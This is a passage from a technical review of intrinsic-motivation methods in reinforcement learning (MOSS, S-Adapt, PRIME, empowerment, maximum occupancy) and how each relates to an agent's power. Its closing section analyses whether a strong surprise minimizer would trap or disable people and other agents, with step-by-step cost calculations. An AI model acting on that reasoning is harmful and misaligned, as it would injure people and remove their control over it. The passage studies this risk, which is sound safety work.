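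The spread of the results gives no clear sign that competition made training unstable. After task training, the standard error for Adversarial Surprise averaged about 23 points over the twelve tasks, compared with 16 for RND and about 25 for Proto-RL, which seeks varied states without an opponent. However, training on the task may have corrected some runs that had gone wrong earlier, so these figures could understate the instability.

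The benchmark's robots also move in deterministic worlds where nothing happens unless they act. The Control policy can keep its observations familiar there by holding still, so the benchmark tests how Adversarial Surprise performs when there is almost nothing to control.

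## Choosing when to raise and when to lower entropy

Adversarial Surprise divides an agent's time between two competing policies, even where the agent has almost nothing to control. Other methods give both drives to a single policy, so they need a way to choose which drive applies at a given moment. Zhao and colleagues give the example of a butler robot that does routine chores most days but may one day have to put out a fire. Its designer cannot know how much of its time will be routine. Their method selects the drive according to a timetable. Hugessen and colleagues let the agent learn from feedback whether to raise or lower entropy, and Furutanpey and Dustdar look for a single reward that makes the choice unnecessary.

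### MOSS: half an episode for each drive

In MOSS (Mixture of Surprises, NeurIPS 2022), Zhao and colleagues train one network to control an agent that is rewarded for raising entropy in the first half of each episode and for lowering it in the second half. The network's input includes the current state and a skill, a list of 64 numbers that selects a behaviour. The agent draws a new skill every 50 steps, with numbers between 0 and 1 in the first half and between −1 and 0 in the second. Because the two ranges do not overlap, the network can learn a different behaviour for each reward.

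The entropy in question is the joint entropy of two successive states, $H(S,S')$. The agent maximizes

$$H_{\text{raise}}(S,S')-H_{\text{lower}}(S,S'),$$

where the subscripts stand for the two sets of skills. Joint entropy equals $H(S)+H(S'\mid S)$, which is visitation entropy plus the entropy rate. In the four-cell room, the clockwise walker has a joint entropy of 2 bits, the coin tosser has 3 bits, and an agent that stands still has none. The raising skills therefore earn reward for unpredictable steps as well as for varied places.

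A robot's joint angles vary continuously, so the agent can't count how often each state occurs and instead estimates rarity from distance. If $\bar d$ is the average distance from a transition to its nearest neighbours in a sample of past transitions, the reward is $\log(1+\bar d)$ in the first half of the episode and $-\log(1+\bar d)$ in the second. The published pseudocode takes the sample from the agent's whole memory and does not separate transitions from the two halves. A transition is therefore familiar if it is common over training, whereas SMiRL's reward depends on what is common in the current episode.

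If MOSS only raises entropy, it becomes the existing method contrastive intrinsic control (CIC), so comparing the two isolates the effect of the entropy-lowering half. Zhao and colleagues used the same robot benchmark to test Adversarial Surprise. The table gives average scores over each robot's four tasks, after training on the task reward.

| Method | Walker | Four-legged robot | Arm |
|---|---|---|---|
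| MOSS | 791 | 676 | 150 |
| CIC | 783 | 524 | 145 |
| RND | 554 | 648 | 102 |
| Adversarial Surprise | 579 | 420 | 141 |

MOSS beat CIC, the next best method, by 6 percent when scores were averaged over only the middle half of the runs. Nearly all of the gain came from the four-legged robot, where RND, a simple novelty bonus, did almost as well as MOSS.

It is odd that the lowering half helped at all, because nothing in this benchmark moves unless the robot does. The lowering skills were nearly useless on their own. Before task training, the four-legged robot scored 45 for running, 110 for standing and 43 for walking with these skills, compared with 370, 767 and 306 with the raising skills. Zhao and colleagues also varied the share of time that the walker spent raising entropy:

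| Share of time spent raising entropy | Average walker score |
|---|---|
| 30% | 782 |
| 40% | 785 |
| 50% (MOSS) | 791 |
| 60% | 821 |
| 70% | 813 |
| 100% (CIC) | 783 |

Giving a minority share of training to lowering entropy looks best, but the standard error on a single task is as high as 42 points, so this result may be due to chance. Training to lower entropy may also help simply because it gives the network a second kind of practice. Training the second set of skills on an unrelated reward would test this.

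Two other experiments deal more directly with disturbances. In one, random noise altered the walker's actions on about 30 percent of steps. CIC's performance dropped, while MOSS's hardly changed. In the other, the agents played the two Doom scenarios from the SMiRL experiments. MOSS scored 510 in DefendTheLine and 63,497 in TakeCover, compared with 462 and 51,793 for an agent trained only to lower entropy. Zhao and colleagues planned to include CIC in the Doom comparison but give no scores for it, so the results show that adding exploration to a surprise minimizer helps, but do not show whether exploration alone would have done as well.

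The timetable does not depend on what is happening. If the fire breaks out in the first half of the butler's episode, the reward at that moment favors unusual events. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge this limit, and they tried a rule based on the agent's uncertainty. For each kind of skill, the agent measures how much its predictions of future reward vary from skill to skill. It switches to the other kind when that kind's variation has grown by at least 10 percent since the last check. On the four-legged robot, the average score rose from 676 to 707 with this rule. The walking score rose from 635 to 758, but the standing score fell from 911 to 869. The researchers had tuned the 10 percent threshold on this robot and found that the best value varied between robots, so they kept the timetable as their main method.

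### S-Adapt: learning the direction from feedback

Hugessen and colleagues treat the choice as a bandit problem, named after slot machines ("one-armed bandits"). A gambler faces several machines with unknown payouts and has to balance playing the best one so far against trying the others. In their method, S-Adapt, the two machines are minimizing surprise and maximizing it. The agent keeps one direction for a whole episode, with the matching reward from the first section, and the payout arrives at the end:

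$$f=\left|\frac{H_{\text{episode}}-H_{\text{random}}}{H_{\text{random}}}\right|.$$

Here $H_{\text{episode}}$ is the entropy of the states the agent visited in the episode, and $H_{\text{random}}$ is the average entropy for an agent that acts at random, which the researchers measure once before training. If the entropy is 10 bits for the random agent, 4 for a minimizer and 13 for a maximizer, the signal is 0.6 for the minimizer and 0.3 for the maximizer, so S-Adapt favours minimizing.

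To keep checking the other option, the algorithm picks the direction with the higher value of

$$\bar f+c\sqrt{\frac{\ln m}{n}},$$

where $\bar f$ is that direction's average signal so far, $m$ is the number of episodes, $n$ is how many of them used that direction, and $c$ sets how much the algorithm explores. With signals fixed at 0.6 and 0.3 and $c=\sqrt2$, the value used in most of the experiments, S-Adapt would still spend about 80 of the first 1,000 episodes maximizing. In practice the signals change as the agent learns. A direction that is slow to learn may look worse than it is, and the extra trials give it some chance to catch up.

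The policy takes as input the state, the density model's parameters and whether to raise or lower entropy, so one network can learn to do both, as in MOSS.

Hugessen and colleagues trained five agents per setting for 10 million steps. They designed the maze and the butterfly field to favor opposite drives, and took Tetris from the SMiRL experiments.

| Environment | Direction S-Adapt settled on | What the agent did |
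|---|---|---|
| Maze, 10×10 and 32×32 | Maximize | Found the goal consistently |
| Butterflies, 32×32 | Minimize | Caught more than half of the butterflies |
| Butterflies, 10×10 | Maximize | Avoided the butterflies |
| Tetris | Minimize | Survived to the 200-step limit |

In Tetris, the agent learned better by minimizing surprise than by training on the task's own reward. According to the paper's appendix, that reward was −100 for losing and 0 at every other step, so the agent had little to learn from until it lost. The result on the small butterfly field fits poorly with the researchers' statement that S-Adapt earns high task rewards in all of these environments, since the task there is to catch butterflies.

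Hugessen and colleagues also tested S-Adapt on MinAtar, a set of five simplified Atari games that they had not chosen for their entropy. They report that S-Adapt consistently chose to raise or lower entropy according to which changed it more. In Freeway and Breakout, it scored about as well as an agent trained on the game's score. In Seaquest, Space Invaders and Asterix, the agent trained on the score ended with about the same entropy as a random agent, so learning to control entropy did little to help S-Adapt play these games.

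In the original Freeway, with image observations, S-Adapt scored slightly more than a pure maximizer, and a pure minimizer scored zero. Fickinger and colleagues had found that SMiRL did well in Freeway, so the result for minimizers seems to depend on the implementation. Hugessen and colleagues suggest that mixing minimization and maximization produced behaviour that neither would produce alone, but the evidence is weak because there were only five runs and S-Adapt's lead over the maximizer was small.

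### How the density of butterflies reverses the choice

The minimizer catches butterflies because they move, and the maximizer leaves them free. On the large map, Hugessen and colleagues varied how many there were:

| Density | Random agent | S-Adapt |
|---|---|---|
| Very high and high | Catches many | Maximizes and avoids them |
| Medium and low | Falls in between | Switches back and forth |
| Very low | Catches hardly any | Minimizes and catches nearly all |

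The signal explains the reversal. Both directions have the same divisor, $H_{\text{random}}$, so only the distances matter. Once the agent has learned both behaviours, S-Adapt prefers to minimize exactly when

$$H_{\text{random}}>\frac{H_{\min}+H_{\max}}{2},$$

where $H_{\min}$ and $H_{\max}$ are the entropies that the minimizer and the maximizer reach. Suppose these are 2 and 10 bits in two fields, with a midpoint of 6. In a crowded field, a random agent bumps into most of the butterflies and ends with 4 bits, so S-Adapt maximizes. In a sparse field, it misses most of them and ends with 9 bits, so S-Adapt minimizes.

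This condition is equivalent to a negative entropy gap, the measure Berseth and colleagues use to identify unstable environments. S-Adapt in effect estimates the sign of the gap during training, so the designer doesn't have to train two agents first. But if an agent could raise entropy a great deal and lower it by nearly as much, S-Adapt would tend to teach it only to raise entropy.

### Does a departure from randomness measure control?

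Hugessen and colleagues argue that a random agent cannot control entropy because it does not respond to what happens, so an agent whose entropy differs greatly from the random agent's must be controlling it. But a large difference does not always take skill. In the empty four-cell room, a random walker already has the maximum visitation entropy of 2 bits, and an agent that stands still has 0. The signal is 1 for standing still and 0 for the best possible tour, so S-Adapt would choose to stand still. S-Adapt avoided this dark-room problem in the maze because random steps cover a maze badly, which left more entropy to gain than to lose.

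Skill can also leave entropy unchanged. In the three MinAtar games where entropy control gave little help, an agent trained on the score would receive a signal near zero, however well it played. An agent that can walk to any cell of the four-cell room on request, and visits all four equally often, would also receive a signal of zero.

The random agent is also a shifting baseline. In the crowded field, it catches many butterflies without responding to them, so the signal gives a minimizer little credit for catching them deliberately. It gives more credit for dodging them, which is harder there. This reasonably measures improvement over chance, but an agent is no less able to catch butterflies just because a random agent would catch many too. The baseline also depends on how the designer lists the actions. Listing "stand still" twice would make the random agent move less, which would probably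 lower its entropy and could tip the choice toward maximizing, but it would not change the agent's empowerment.

S-Adapt also has to choose between raising and lowering entropy for a whole episode. A maze with butterflies in some of its rooms might call for both, but the agent would have to either explore the entire maze or lower entropy throughout it. Hugessen and colleagues propose extending the method to agents that can switch between the two at any time.

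### PRIME: one reward with no chosen direction

In July 2026, Furutanpey and Dustdar proposed PRIME, which does not switch between raising and lowering entropy. They object that switching between opposite rewards changes what the agent is trying to learn even when the environment stays the same. This is less of a problem for S-Adapt than they imply, because its policy receives the direction of the switch as an input, and the reward for any given input stays fixed. The objection applies better to MOSS, whose rewards drift as the agent's memory fills.

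Their target reward for action $a$ in state $s$ is information gain minus a penalty for noise:

$$U(s,a)=I(\theta;S'\mid s,a,D)-\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_\theta\big[H(S'\mid s,a,\theta)\big].$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the unknown facts about the environment, $D$ for the agent's data so far, and $\lambda$ for the weight of the penalty, which is 0.5 in the experiments. Information gain is total expected surprise minus the part due to noise, so $U$ also equals total expected surprise minus $(1+\lambda)$ times the part due to noise.

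Suppose an agent can pull an unlabelled lever or toss a coin. The lever always does the same thing, but the agent does not know whether it turns a light on or off.

| Action | Total surprise | Noise | Information gain | $U$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pull the lever for the first time | 1 bit | 0 | 1 bit | 1 |
| Pull it again | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Toss the coin | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 | −0.5 |

The agent pulls the lever first, and then its only remaining incentive is to avoid the coin. Furutanpey and Dustdar describe this as surprise minimization emerging from curiosity. It is narrower than SMiRL's surprise minimization because it penalizes only outcomes that the agent can't predict from its own action. For example, an agent that knows a quiet building well can walk through it all day without penalty.

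### From the formula to a working reward

The agent cannot compute $U$ directly, so PRIME estimates its parts. The researchers first planned to measure information gain by how much five networks disagree in their predictions of future reward. The networks soon agreed almost perfectly, and their disagreement shrank to roughly one ten-millionth. The reward therefore relies on a count:

$$0.405\,\tanh^2\!\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{N+1}}\right),$$

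where $N$ is the number of times the agent has already taken that action in that situation. The bonus is 0.23 when $N=0$, 0.15 when $N=1$ and 0.004 when $N=99$.

To estimate noise, the agent measures how much the next state varies when it takes the same action in similar situations. It uses three detectors and takes the largest reading. Before applying the penalty, it subtracts part of the novelty it expects over the next four steps, so a noisy step toward something new may not be penalized. It keeps everything that defines the reward fixed for 1,000 steps, then updates it.

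During each of these windows, the learning problem has a fixed reward and a single solution, though the reward can change from one window to the next. Furutanpey and Dustdar also prove that the rewards are bounded. These results hold exactly for the count, but two others need stronger assumptions. The proof that the noise estimates approach their true values requires smoothly varying functions and data whose dependence on the past fades quickly enough. The proof that only the noise penalty eventually remains requires each network to converge, which the researchers do not establish. The theory also assumes that the agent sees the full state, so it does not address the hiding problem that motivated IC2.

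A count is also a rough substitute for information. The bonus for a hundredth attempt is the same whether the agent learned everything on the first attempt or still has much to learn. Elmoznino and colleagues describe a more direct estimate, learning progress, which compares how well the agent's model predicts an observation before and after learning from it. If the agent's initial beliefs match the true range of possible environments, learning progress equals information gain on average.

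### What PRIME did on Maze and Butterflies

Furutanpey and Dustdar gave PRIME the same settings in the small maze and the small butterfly field. The field had six butterflies, which did not return once caught. They ran each method 15 times. "Best stretch" is the best average over 20 consecutive episodes. Disagreement is a novelty bonus like the one IC2's exploration policy received.

| Method | Butterflies caught, all of training | Butterflies caught, best stretch | Maze exits reached, best stretch |
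|---|---|---|---|
| PRIME | 3.47 | 5.01 | 79% |
| RND | 3.26 | 4.32 | 100% |
| SMiRL | 2.71 | 3.94 | 1% |
| Disagreement | 1.72 | 2.99 | 100% |
| Trained on the task reward | 4.11 | 5.66 | 93% |

PRIME caught more butterflies than any other agent without a task reward, and it usually learned to reach the maze exit. SMiRL failed in the maze, and Disagreement caught fewer butterflies than an agent moving at random. But RND also succeeded in both environments, and it did better than PRIME in the maze, so these two tests do not show that an agent needs PRIME's reward to handle both kinds of environment.

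PRIME's success in the maze did not last, and in the final 20 episodes it reached the exit only 4 percent of the time. The other agents without a task reward also declined. Furutanpey and Dustdar consider this expected, because an agent that has learned the whole maze has no reason to prefer the exit. They suggest saving the policy at its peak and training it on a task from there. A designer without a task score would need another way to recognize the peak, and the researchers say a fading novelty bonus is a sign that the agent has learned a region.

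The butterfly result is also weaker evidence for the theory than it appears. PRIME's count distinguishes situations by the agent's position, its action and the number of butterflies still alive, so each catch starts separate counts for up to 500 combinations of position and action. Furutanpey and Dustdar themselves describe PRIME in this environment as a novelty seeker, drawn mainly by the falling number of butterflies.

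The count excludes the butterflies' positions. The researchers justify this by noting that the butterflies move at random, so the agent can't learn anything about how the environment works from where they are. The choice is sensible, but it means the designer has already told the agent which changes are noise and which are worth pursuing. If the agent observed images instead, it would have to work that out for itself, and it would need something other than a simple table of counts.

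The noise penalty had little effect in these experiments. Late in training on Butterflies, the measured variance averaged 0.0023. This corresponds to a penalty of at most about 0.002, compared with a novelty bonus of about 0.006. In 70 percent of the batches, the expected novelty cancelled the penalty entirely. When the researchers turned off this cancellation, catches fell only from 3.47 to 3.34 per episode, and the difference was not statistically significant after they corrected for multiple comparisons.

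Whether the agent moves from curiosity to avoiding noise, as it is supposed to, is therefore still untested. The butterflies disappear as the agent catches them, so neither environment has a lasting source of noise, such as a television that the agent can avoid but not switch off. Furutanpey and Dustdar leave that test and a direct comparison with MOSS and S-Adapt to later work.

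## Which drive better captures power

Researchers judged MOSS, S-Adapt and PRIME mostly by game scores, robot tasks and butterflies caught, which are weak measures of how much power either drive gives an agent in general. The answer also depends on the definition of power, which could be the number of states an agent can reach, how well it could do on average over many possible goals, or how reliably it can bring about an outcome that someone has chosen.

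### Reach, average value and reliability

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, made the average over goals precise. A goal here is a reward function $R$ that gives every state a value. Let $V^*_R(s)$ be the total reward an agent could expect from state $s$ if it pursued that goal perfectly, with later rewards discounted by $\gamma$. The power of the state is

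$$\mathrm{POWER}(s)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_R\big[V^*_R(s)-R(s)\big].$$

The subtraction removes the reward for starting in $s$, which the agent cannot influence. The factor in front turns the total into an average per step.

Suppose each room's value is drawn independently and uniformly from 0 to 1. An agent in a hub with exits to four different rooms moves to the most valuable one and stays there. The highest of $n$ such draws averages $n/(n+1)$, so the hub is worth 0.8 on average. A closet with no exit offers no choice, so it is worth 0.5 on average.

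The four rooms from the section on empowerment show how the three measures differ. (Buttons in the slippery hub work 70 percent of the time, and those in the noisy room have random results.)

| Place | Rooms where the agent can end up | Average value over goals | Chance of reaching a chosen outside room |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable hub | 4 | 0.8 | 100% |
| Slippery hub | 4 | 0.68 | 70% |
| Noisy room | 4 | 0.5 | 25% |
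| Closet | 1 | 0.5 | 0% |

Neither variety nor predictability alone is enough to identify the reliable hub. A novelty seeker would choose the noisy room and a surprise minimizer would choose the closet, but the two are equally poor places to pursue a goal.

Empowerment is the closest match, since it is highest in the reliable hub and zero in both the noisy room and the closet. But it is not proportional to average value. The slippery hub has only a third of the reliable hub's empowerment (0.64 of 2 bits), but 60 percent of its advantage over the closet in average value. A hub with 16 exits has twice the empowerment of one with four, while its average value rises only from 0.8 to 0.94. Turner and colleagues note that their measure gives intuitive answers in some situations where empowerment does not.

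Reach can also overstate power when an agent can visit a room but not stay there. In one example, an agent can remain in one room or alternate between it and a second room. Because it can spend only every other step in the second room, its power is about 0.58 when it cares about the distant future, compared with 0.67 if it could remain in either room. A record of visited rooms would count both rooms in either case.

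### What the closet costs

A surprise minimizer that moves from the hub to the closet lowers its power from 0.8 to 0.5, and nothing in its reward discourages the move.

The loss depends on the closet being inescapable. Turner and colleagues prove that if an agent can move from either of two states to the other in one step with certainty, and values lie between 0 and 1, the power of the two states differs by at most $1-\gamma$. With $\gamma=0.99$, an agent in a closet with an unlocked door to the hub has at most 0.01 less power than it would have in the hub. It has almost all the same options but does not use them. The dark-room problem therefore involves a loss of power only if the room is hard to leave, or if the agent gives up something by waiting there.

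The figures also depend on the distribution of goals. If the only thing of value is in the closet, the closet has the most power. Turner and colleagues address this with a symmetry argument. If the closet and the four rooms beyond the hub have five different values, the highest value is outside the closet in four fifths of the possible arrangements, so the hub is the better choice for most goals. They prove more generally that when one choice leads to a copy of everything another choice offers, plus something extra, most distributions of goals give the first choice at least as much power.

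Their result describes what most goals have in common, and a preference for familiar states can be an exception. A quiet closet suits a surprise minimizer because little can happen there, and for the same reason it is a bad place to pursue most other goals.

### When lowering entropy adds power

Suppose a storm closes three of the hub's four exits, chosen at random, on half of the agent's visits. The hub is still worth 0.8 in good weather, but in a storm the agent has to accept the one open room, worth 0.5 on average. This lowers the hub's average value to 0.65. If the agent can prevent the storms permanently, the value returns to 0.8.

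A surprise minimizer also has a reason to stop this storm. Even if it always heads for the same exit, it finds that exit closed three times in eight and ends up elsewhere. The room it enters has an entropy of 1.55 bits. Stopping the storm brings this to zero, but so does moving into the closet:

| What the agent does | Entropy of where it ends up | Average value over goals |
|---|---|---|
| Puts up with the storm | 1.55 bits | 0.65 |
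| Moves into the closet | 0 | 0.5 |
| Stops the storm | 0 | 0.8 |

The two remedies reduce entropy by the same amount, but one raises the agent's power and the other lowers it by an equal amount. S-Adapt's signal measures how far entropy departs from that of a random agent, so it would be the same for both.

Lowering entropy adds power here because the storm destroys options, but it can reduce power when a disturbance creates options. Suppose the hub has one permanent exit, and a ferry that arrives on half of the agent's visits gives access to three more rooms. This hub is also worth 0.65, but its value falls to 0.5 if the agent stops the ferry. A surprise minimizer whose state description includes the ferry would still gain by stopping it, because the ferry's arrivals add 1 bit of entropy. A flickering light on the wall also adds entropy, but it doesn't open or close any exit, so switching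 it off leaves the agent's power unchanged.

SMiRL's best results come from environments that resemble the storm. In Tetris, uncleared blocks leave less and less room for new pieces. A robot that falls off its pedestal has fewer useful movements. The moving particles in IC2's rooms are closer to the flickering light, since stopping them doesn't let the agent do anything it couldn't do before.

### Roaming and staying alive

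Two studies of agents that must eat to survive directly compare the maximum occupancy principle, which rewards variety along the agent's whole future path, with empowerment and expected free energy. Neither study includes SMiRL, so the agent that minimizes expected free energy is the closest to a surprise minimizer.

*Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space* (Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues, 2024) is the revised version of the 2022 paper that introduced the maximum-occupancy principle. It describes an arena of four rooms with food in a corner of each, where an agent loses one unit of energy per step and dies at zero. Over 50,000 steps, the maximum-occupancy agent entered all four rooms, and it visited every location unless the food supplied little energy. When it was hungry, with 5 units of energy left out of 100, it moved toward food with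 little or no variation.

The empowerment agent, which looked five steps ahead, went back and forth between the middle of a room and a food source. The expected-free-energy agent looked 200 steps ahead but also kept to a limited part of the arena. A second test used a cart with a hinged pole, and the run ended if the pole tilted more than 36 degrees. The maximum-occupancy agent swung the pole from side to side, while the other two kept it near upright.

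Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues explain the contrast by proving that an agent minimizing expected free energy in a known environment has a deterministic best policy. If the environment is also deterministic and the agent plans without a time limit, it behaves like an agent that earns 1 point for every step it stays alive. Such an agent has no reason to use the rest of the arena once it has a safe routine.

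These tests favour the maximum-occupancy agent because they measure the variety of its movements, which is close to what it maximizes. The short planning horizon also limits the empowerment agent. Small pushes can send an upright pole in many directions, so keeping it upright preserves options even if the agent rarely uses them.

The principle can also make an agent value variety for its own sake. When Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues rewarded random transitions as well as varied actions, the agent was more attracted to a room where its moves had random results. Agents that gave enough weight to the future spent less time there, because they could not count on finding food. In another test, the agent could open or close a fence around a pet that wandered at random. An agent rewarded only for varied actions left the fence open about half the time. An agent rewarded equally for varied actions and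 varied states, which included the pet's position, left it open nearly all the time. This gave the pet more freedom but reduced the variety of the agent's own actions.

In September 2026, Mylonas and Moreno-Bote extended the comparison to agents that cannot tell from a distance whether there is food. Their 5-by-5 grid has food sources in two opposite corners. A meal supplies 15 units of energy, up to a maximum of 30. The active-inference agent, which minimizes expected free energy, prefers all states except death equally.

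How that agent behaves depends on a setting $d$, which controls how strictly it follows the plan with the best score. At $d=0.5$ it often deviates from the best plan, and it survived 539 steps on average. At $d=10$ it survived 4,883 steps, but it spent 99.8 percent of its time on one food source and typically visited only 6 of the 25 cells. The maximum-occupancy agent lived about as long as an active-inference agent with $d=0.8$, and the two make the fairest comparison:

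| Measure | Maximum occupancy | Active inference, $d=0.8$ |
|---|---|---|
| Trips between the food sources per 1,000 steps | 13.3 | 3.8 |
| Time spent on a food source | 26% | 41% |
| Time spent two or more steps from food | 42% | 22% |

The maximum-occupancy agent therefore used much more of the grid for a similar lifespan. No value of $d$ gave the active-inference agent the same combination of survival and coverage. Both agents became less random as their energy fell. The maximum-occupancy agent roamed when its energy was above about 15 units and concentrated on getting to food when it was below that. According to Mylonas and Moreno-Bote, Kiefer holds that the two drives differ mainly in how they keep the agent alive. The dislike of death is explicit in active inference and only implicit in maximum occupancy.

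An active-inference agent has little reason to travel in the grid, because it can both eat and learn at a single food source. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote expect it to explore more in a world with unknown facts in many places. The empowerment agent is at a different disadvantage. It plans only five steps ahead and the food sources are eight steps apart, so from one source it cannot take the other into account. A ten-step horizon would have required too much computation.

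The active-inference agent's stated preferences imply a penalty of about 1,382 for dying, but the researchers used 100. With the higher penalty, agents lived far longer and covered less of the grid. The lower penalty therefore made this rival agent explore more than its stated preferences implied, although the choice hardly mattered at high values of $d$.

An agent with full energy can reach any cell in this grid, whether or not it usually goes there, and it loses all of these options when it dies. The maximum-occupancy agent uses its options more, as its trips between food sources show, but the cautious active-inference agent keeps them for longer. Which agent has more power therefore depends on whether the goals it might have can wait until it is well fed, and on how many of them it has time to pursue before it dies.

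### Progress in an open-ended game

In *Intrinsically-Motivated Humans and Agents in Open-World Exploration*, Lidayan, Du and colleagues (2025) looked for the same drives in people. Participants played Crafter, a game similar to Minecraft, for up to 20 minutes with no assigned goal. They could gather wood and stone, build tools, fight and find food. The analysis covers 24 adults, 26 of the 51 children recruited, three kinds of trained agent with 13 training runs each, and a random agent.

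The researchers counted achievements such as making a tool, then calculated three quantities from each player's record. Entropy measured the spread of situations the player had been in. Information gain measured how new the player's combinations of situation and action were. Empowerment measured how much the player's next action could influence the next situation, estimated from the player's earlier play.

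Entropy and empowerment each correlated with progress in both adults and children, at the 5 percent significance level. Information gain did not. The researchers suggest that a player can gain a lot of information by trying every action everywhere, even though most actions do nothing. *What can AI Learn from Human Exploration?*, an earlier version from 2023, reported a link between information gain and progress in humans, so the finding on information gain seems to depend on the analysis.

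Entropy rose quickly at the start of play and then levelled off, while empowerment kept rising. Lidayan and colleagues infer that entropy may be the better guide for beginners and empowerment for more advanced players. This is plausible in a game where players must find stone before they can build tools with it. The order differs from the one in PRIME, where curiosity gives way to avoiding noise.

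Part of the correlation probably comes from how the researchers described a situation. They recorded what the player was facing and carrying and any improvement in health or supplies, but not ordinary movement. Making a new tool counts as an achievement, and it also adds to entropy by creating a new situation and to empowerment by making new actions effective. A measure based on the player's position on the map might have given a different result. Empowerment estimates from a short record are also biased, because an action tried only once appears perfectly reliable.

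The correlations do not show that people pursue entropy or empowerment, since a skilled player would gain both while pursuing other goals. Entropy was a poor guide to what the trained agents were rewarded for, as the one rewarded for varied states ended with lower entropy than the others. An agent trained to stay alive and reach the game's achievements matched or beat the agents with intrinsic rewards on most measures of progress. Adults did better than all the agents with intrinsic rewards.

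Choosing particular outcomes may also matter. Among ten children who talked to themselves enough for their speech to be analysed, those who stated goals more often reached more achievements in each game (correlation 0.8). The sample is tiny and the analysis was exploratory, but neither entropy nor empowerment specifies which outcome a player should choose.

### Knowledge and control

An agent may need knowledge to use its options well, and a drive that preserves options does not always lead it to acquire that knowledge. In October 2026, Viteri and colleagues showed this with an imaginary machine whose alarm rings once after an unknown delay or never rings. On the first step, the agent makes a permanent choice:

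- If it inspects the machine, it learns whether the alarm will ever ring, but the machine's display then goes blank for good.
- If it plays with the machine, the display stays on. The agent can choose the digit it shows, while a coin toss decides the colour. The agent never gets another chance to inspect.

The agent can hear the alarm in both cases. To compare the choices, Viteri and colleagues ask whether someone with the records of one policy could imitate the records another would have produced, whatever the truth about the alarm. Someone with the records of an inspection can easily imitate the records of play, because the rule for the display is known and coin tosses can supply the colours. But the records of play don't reveal what an inspection would have found, because the alarm might still ring later however long the machine has been silent. Any guess therefore has a worst-case error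 of at least 1/2.

They then worked out what a perfect maximizer of each reward would do. Some rewards needed a different small environment, again with one unknown fact that the agent could choose to learn. The last column gives the error in imitating the informative choice, where 0 is perfect.

| Reward | Environment | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Surprising observations | Alarm | 1/2 |
| Empowerment | Alarm | 1/2 |
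| Spread of visited states | Three states | 1/2 |
| DIAYN's varied skills | Five states | 1/4 to 1/2 |
| Maximum occupancy | Five states | 1/3 |
| Information gain, with later rewards discounted | Alarm | 0 |

The errors do not rank the drives, because the environments differ, but they do show that perfect optimization would not fix these failures. The surprise seeker chooses the display for its random colours, and the empowerment agent chooses it for the digit the agent can control.

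Even information gain can fail to give the agent a reason to inspect. If the agent counts all future rewards equally over an endless run, it gets 2 bits whether it inspects or just waits. Viteri and colleagues prove that this cannot happen if there are finitely many possible worlds and the agent gives each a nonzero initial probability. Information gain then rewards every strict improvement in what the agent could learn.

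A measure based on records favours information gain. It also does not count keeping control of the display, because anyone can imitate the display's past outputs without being able to change what it shows next. Playing is better for an agent whose goal is to display a particular digit, while inspecting is better for one that needs to know whether to prepare for an alarm. The example distinguishes exploration from power, and an average over goals would have to include both kinds of goal.

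A surprise minimizer's choice follows from Viteri and colleagues' numbers, although they did not test such an agent. Inspecting leads to 3 bits of expected surprise in total, including the surprise of the answer. Playing leads to 4 bits, plus another bit each time the display changes colour at random. A surprise minimizer would therefore inspect the machine, and it would learn the answer as a side effect of turning off the display. If inspecting left the display running and playing turned it off, the agent would play instead, provided the run was long enough. It would still hear the alarm if it rang, but it would not learn in advance whether it would ring.

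## Would a strong surprise minimizer suppress every source of disturbance?

A surprise minimizer would inspect the alarm machine because inspecting it turns off a display that changes at random. People, animals and other robots also do things that the agent cannot foresee, so it may have the same reason to stop them. The argument runs as follows:

1. The agent loses reward whenever something in its state description changes in a way that its model does not expect.
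2. Other agents cause many such changes, because they learn, react to what the agent does, and pursue aims it cannot observe.
3. If the agent confines or disables another agent, it pays a cost once and then stops losing that reward.
4. Over a long enough run, the saving exceeds the cost.
5. A more capable agent can plan further ahead and stop others with less effort, so it finds more disturbances worth stopping.

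The reward includes no penalty for suppressing a source of disturbance. If a person and a bouncing ball add the same number of bits of surprise, the agent gains the same amount by stopping either.

Rhinehart and colleagues raise this possibility at the end of their paper on IC2. They write that if several robots with IC2's niche-based rewards shared an environment, each would probably learn to trap or disable the others to remove its uncertainty about them. Without safeguards, such a robot might also trap or destroy living things, unless it estimated that cooperating with them would avoid more uncertainty. The researchers did not test either case, and call for a precise account of where using the method would be undesirable.

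The five steps show only that stopping a disturbance can be better than putting up with it. The agent might do better still by hiding, by learning to predict the disturbance, or by cooperating with whoever causes it.

### Hiding or stopping

Suppose a disturbance causes an agent 1 bit of surprise per step. Stopping it permanently adds 20 bits once, because the agent has to pass through unfamiliar states to do it. Hiding from it adds 5 bits once and then 0.1 bits per step, because a little of the disturbance still reaches the agent.

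| Steps | Put up with it | Hide | Stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 bits | 5.5 bits | 20 bits |
| 20 | 20 bits | 7 bits | 20 bits |
| 100 | 100 bits | 15 bits | 20 bits |
| 150 | 150 bits | 20 bits | 20 bits |
| 1,000 | 1,000 bits | 105 bits | 20 bits |

Hiding is the cheapest choice from the sixth step until step 150, where it costs as much as stopping. After that, stopping is cheaper.

An agent that discounts the future may never reach that point. With a discount factor of 0.99, the value Rhinehart and colleagues used, hiding produces a discounted total of at most 15 bits of surprise, however long the run, compared with 20 bits for stopping the disturbance. The agent would prefer to stop the disturbance only if its discount factor were above about 0.993.

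The result also depends on how much of the disturbance reaches the agent in its hiding place. If the hiding place keeps everything out, stopping the source never leads to less total surprise than hiding. If one hiding place shields the agent from ten such sources and lets in only 0.1 bits per step, and stopping all ten adds 200 bits of surprise, the agent has to stay for 1,950 steps before stopping them leads to less total surprise than hiding.

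A reward based on beliefs, the usual remedy for hiding, makes hiding much less attractive and so strengthens the incentive to suppress the disturbance. Suppose the agent's model keeps track of the disturbance while it is out of view, and the agent remains uncertain by 1 bit at every step. Hiding then scores 5 bits worse than tolerating the disturbance, and stopping it becomes the best choice at step 21 instead of step 151. This effect holds for the niche-creation reward but not for the IC2 reward, whose bonus for uncertainty cancels the penalty for staying uncertain.

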